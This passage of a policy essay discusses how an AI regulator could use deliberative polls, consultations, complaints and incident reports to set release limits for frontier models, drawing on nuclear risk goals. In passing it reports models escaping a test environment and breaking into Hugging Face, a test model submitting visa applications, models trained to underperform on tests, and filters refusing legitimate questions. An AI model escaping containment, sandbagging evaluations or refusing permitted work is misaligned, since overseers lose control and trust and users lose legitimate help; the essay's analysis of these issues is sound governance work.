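Secrecy is harder to work around than time pressure. Publishing detailed results on how a model assists a cyberattack could help attackers, and developers don't want competitors to see their methods. If the evidence is withheld for these reasons, people responding to a consultation can't correct errors in it. Officials could show it to a small group of citizens after security checks, but the checks are slow, and the people who agreed to them and passed would probably be less typical of the public than those first recruited. People outside the group also couldn't judge whether the briefing had been fair.

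Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise in which officials keep their tests classified but publish screening criteria, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government would review their model. A regulator could similarly ask the public in advance what should happen for each possible test result, such as "the model doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task". Participants would need to understand the possible results, but would not need to know which one a particular model produced. Once staff had the real result, they would apply the answer the public had already given.

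Rare disasters leave almost no record to learn from. If each release had a chance *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of 30 releases without one would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. That is 5% when *p* is 9.5%, so 30 releases without a disaster cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk of almost one in ten for each release. Ruling out a risk above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 releases without a disaster. Even that calculation makes the record look more reassuring than it is, because it assumes that the next model is no more dangerous than the last.

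People abroad use the same models and may suffer from the same attacks. In June they lost access to Fable and Mythos because of an order from a government they did not elect. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a proportional world sample of 500 people would include about 20 Americans, and an American regulator could hardly justify limits based on that sample. Asking the same questions of separate samples in several countries would avoid the problem, and the organisers of Meta's forums have run such events in nine countries. But the regulator would still have to decide how much foreigners' views should count, which its statute may not allow it to do.

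| Tool | Window of weeks | Secret evidence | Rare, severe harms | People abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultation | Too slow for one release, but workable for general rules | Commenters can't check what they can't see | Can bring out dangers that officials overlooked | Anyone may write, but few will |
| Public dialogue | Too slow unless a panel already exists | A small group could see some of it in confidence | Shows why people accept or refuse a risk | Only if recruiters go there |
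| Deliberative poll | Too slow for one release, but workable for limits set in advance | Can ask about possible results instead of actual ones | Can measure tolerance, if the questions are well designed | Needs a sample in each country |
| Complaint data | Arrives quickly, but only after release | Complainants bring their own evidence | Records nothing until harm occurs | Depends on who knows where to complain |

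### What incident reports and complaints can add

Complaint data is a poor guide to the harms that matter most to a release decision. When a hacker empties someone's bank account, the victim will rarely know whether the hacker used an AI model, let alone which one, but users can see when a model refuses an honest question. A complaint line for AI would therefore probably receive far more complaints about safeguards that are too strict than about safeguards that are too weak, whatever the true balance of harm. That would add to the gaps in complaint rates between different kinds of victim.

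Complaints about refusals would still be useful, because they show where safeguards block legitimate requests. If 300 nurses report that a model won't discuss safe doses of a common painkiller, officials can check by asking the model themselves. They can then ask the company to fix the problem without knowing how many other nurses have had it.

To learn about dangers, regulators rely more on reports that companies have to make themselves. The rules differ considerably between places.

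| | European Union | California | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of models that pose systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | AI companies, at the White House task force's demand |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None in law |
| What the public can do | Complain about a suspected breach of the rules | Report a critical safety incident | Nothing comparable announced by October |

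The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident to include a death, serious damage to someone's health and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the Commission has also opened separate complaint tools for the public and for companies that build on another company's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

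The public tool lets any person or organisation report a suspected breach of the rules that the AI Office enforces. This helps with enforcement but does little to show what the public values, because a citizen who thinks the rules allow a model that is too dangerous, or forbid one that would do a lot of good, has no breach to report.

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Act's rules for model providers already applied, but the Commission could not enforce them until August.

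California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must also give the public a way to report them. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. New York has also passed laws on frontier models. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

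*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House task force told companies in October to report rogue behaviour in their products and correct it immediately. The directive was prompted by an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for labs to give early warning of breaches and hacks. The task force warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification, but no statute sets a penalty for delay.

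Near-miss reports are the best evidence a reporting system can supply about disasters that have not happened. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied reactor faults to estimate how close each came to damaging the core. It can do this because engineers know which other safety systems would also have had to fail. Nobody yet has a comparable account of how a model's escape from a test environment might lead to mass harm, so AI incidents can show that a kind of failure is possible but not how likely the disaster is.

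### How nuclear regulators put a number on acceptable risk

The NRC also had to decide how small the chance of a disaster should be. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, it held workshops with outside experts, published a draft policy for comment in 1982 and tested a revised version before adopting its safety goals in August 1986.

The goals tie the risk from a nuclear plant to risks that people already live with. The chance that an average person living near a plant dies promptly in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their chance of dying in all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should likewise be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. NRC staff put the ordinary risks at about 5 in 10,000 and 2 in 1,000 a year, which gives these limits:

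- for prompt death, 0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year
- for fatal cancer, 0.001 × 2 in 1,000 = 2 in a million a year

Inspectors cannot observe a risk of 5 in 10 million, so staff translated the goals into quantities engineers can estimate, such as a chance of core damage below about one in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. The commission meant the goals to guide its general rules and did not require each plant to prove that it met them.

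Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set two thresholds for risk. Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, had written that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and he asked the HSE to set out what it considered tolerable. The HSE published *Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992 after receiving comments. The document treated an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public near any large industrial plant, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, a company had to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

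Two lines would suit an AI regulator, because the public could set the outer limits while staff judged the cases between them. But individual risk is an incomplete measure when one event could hurt everybody. If every person on Earth faced a one-in-a-million annual risk of death from AI, that could mean about 8,000 separate deaths a year, or a one-in-a-million chance each year that everyone dies. Most people would probably not regard the two as equally bad. The HSE later added a separate line for large accidents, and treated a chance above one in 5,000 a year of a single accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable.

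The nuclear bodies could also compare their limits with estimates of the risk, because engineers could calculate the chance of a meltdown from decades of records on pumps and valves, even if they argued over the result. There is no agreed method for calculating the chance of an AI catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer put the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5%, but individual answers ranged from near zero to very high. If a regulator limited the annual risk of catastrophe to one in a million, one qualified expert could say that a model passed comfortably and another that its risk was thousands of times too high. Limits on AI would therefore have to be based on test results from the start, as the NRC's working limits were based on core damage.

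### Asking people about one in a million

Both nuclear regulators heard from the public but chose the numbers themselves. There are good reasons to doubt that the public could choose the numbers, at least if simply asked.

People misjudge small probabilities in a consistent way when they read them in a description. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1992) fitted a formula to people's choices between gambles, in which a loss with probability *p* carries the weight

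w(p) = p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

For a 1% chance, the formula gives a weight of about 0.04, so people acted as if the loss were roughly four times as likely as they had read. For a one-in-a-million chance, it would multiply the probability by about 70, but it is unreliable at such odds because some people worry a lot and others treat the risk as zero.

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested a problem closer to the one regulators face. They told people the chance of a fatal accident at a chemical plant and asked them to judge how safe it was. People who saw only a single number could barely tell very different small probabilities apart. They did better when they also read about familiar risks, such as car accidents, at several points on the probability scale.

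When a survey asks people what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept, their answers are likely to reflect the answer scale as much as their values. If the options run from one in 100 to one in 10,000, many people will pick something in the middle. The same people would probably pick a much smaller number if the options ran from one in a million down. A regulator can check for this by giving random halves of the sample different scales. If the two halves give very different answers, the public has no stable number to report. The 2025 American survey on government tests of AI programs avoided this problem by not asking for a number.

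Public judgments that look like mistakes can reflect values. When the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues compared rankings of 30 risky activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings mostly followed the number of deaths in a typical year. Ordinary people also expected few deaths from nuclear power in a typical year, but they gave weight to the size of a possible disaster and to whether people had any choice about being exposed. A regulator that treated these values as factual errors would discard the information it had asked for.

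A deliberative poll gives participants time to compare risks side by side, hear experts disagree, and choose between packages instead of naming a probability. After a weekend, people can answer a question such as "Should the company use the strict filter or the loose one?", and staff can apply the trade-off their answers imply.

### One arrangement, step by step

If a legislature gave a new regulator 30 days to decide whether each frontier model could be released, the regulator could gather most of the public's views before it received any models.

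The process would begin with a deliberative poll of 600 randomly chosen people. A committee including developers, their critics, security researchers and patients' groups would have to approve the briefing, much as opposing interests approved the briefings in Texas. For each of several possible test results, participants would choose one of four outcomes: general release, release with strict safeguards, access for vetted users only, or no release. With 600 people, the margin of error would be about five points either way, allowing for participants' influence on each other. The regulator could therefore use a 68% majority for vetted access at a given test result, but if participants split 48% to 45%, it would have to say that the public was divided.

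The regulator would then turn the results into draft limits and hold an open consultation for 60 days. Its purpose would be to find errors in the draft, so the number of responses would not matter. A hospital might point out that the definition of a vetted organisation excludes its visiting researchers. A security firm might show that a developer could pass the test by training a model to underperform on it. Officials could check both claims regardless of who made them.

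When a company submitted a model, staff would run the classified tests, compare the results with the limits and announce a decision within 30 days. They would publish which limit they had applied, and a judge with security clearance could read the evidence. Staff would still use judgement, for instance when a model's results fell between two that participants had considered, but anyone could see how far they had moved from what the public had said.

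Sooner or later a model would have an ability that nobody had foreseen. For such cases the regulator could keep a pool of several hundred people who had already learned the basics, and call together 50 of them, chosen at random, for a weekend inside the window. Choosing at random and replacing a third of the pool each year would make members less likely to adopt the officials' outlook. Like a public dialogue, the panel would supply reasons and conditions, and any decision that relied on it should last only until the next full poll.

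After release, complaints and incident reports would trigger reviews under conditions the regulator had set beforehand. One trigger might be a single verified incident of a listed kind, such as a model breaking into an outside system. Another might be reports of refusals from a certain number of different people in one profession, so that one persistent complainant or one company's software could not force a review. All the limits would lapse after a year, because abilities that only one developer's model has today may be common by then.

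The sponsor could still distort the poll by leaving a danger off the list of possible test results. If the briefing covered cyberattacks but not job losses, for example, the limits would ignore jobs. The arrangement is also untested, because no regulator has used a poll to set standing limits for products that did not yet exist. The polls in Texas and South Korea asked about power stations, which engineers understood well.

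### Compared with legislators or experts

A legislature could set the limits itself. Tucker would prefer this, and legislators can weigh AI against everything else the government does. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write a framework with a temporary power to restrict models, compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Members of Congress have introduced several bills, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. But legislatures are slow, and a statute that named particular test scores would probably be out of date before the first court case about it ended.

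Experts could set the limits faster and could see the secret evidence. They are the right people to judge how much a model helps a novice, but their knowledge does not give them a special right to decide how many honest questions a filter should refuse. Many of them also work for the developers. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, note that technical experts work largely in private firms, where engineers' detailed design choices can settle questions of value without public debate. They also warn that risk-based rules can leave open which values are at risk.

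Mulligan and Bamberger doubt that a single central AI regulator is the right solution. They would strengthen the agencies that already know a field, such as health or housing, and involve the people affected at each stage of an AI system's life. This suits decisions about how a hospital or a landlord uses AI. It is less useful for decisions about release, which makes the same model available in every field at once and cannot be reversed if the company publishes the weights.

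The arrangement above works best for choices that a regulator can reverse. If participants misjudge how strict a filter should be, complaints about refusals will show it, and the regulator can change the limit after the next poll. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a legislature has a stronger claim to make that decision, using a poll as advice. Until it acts, companies will keep making the decision, and a regulator without the power to stop them can do little more than publish what the public said it wanted.
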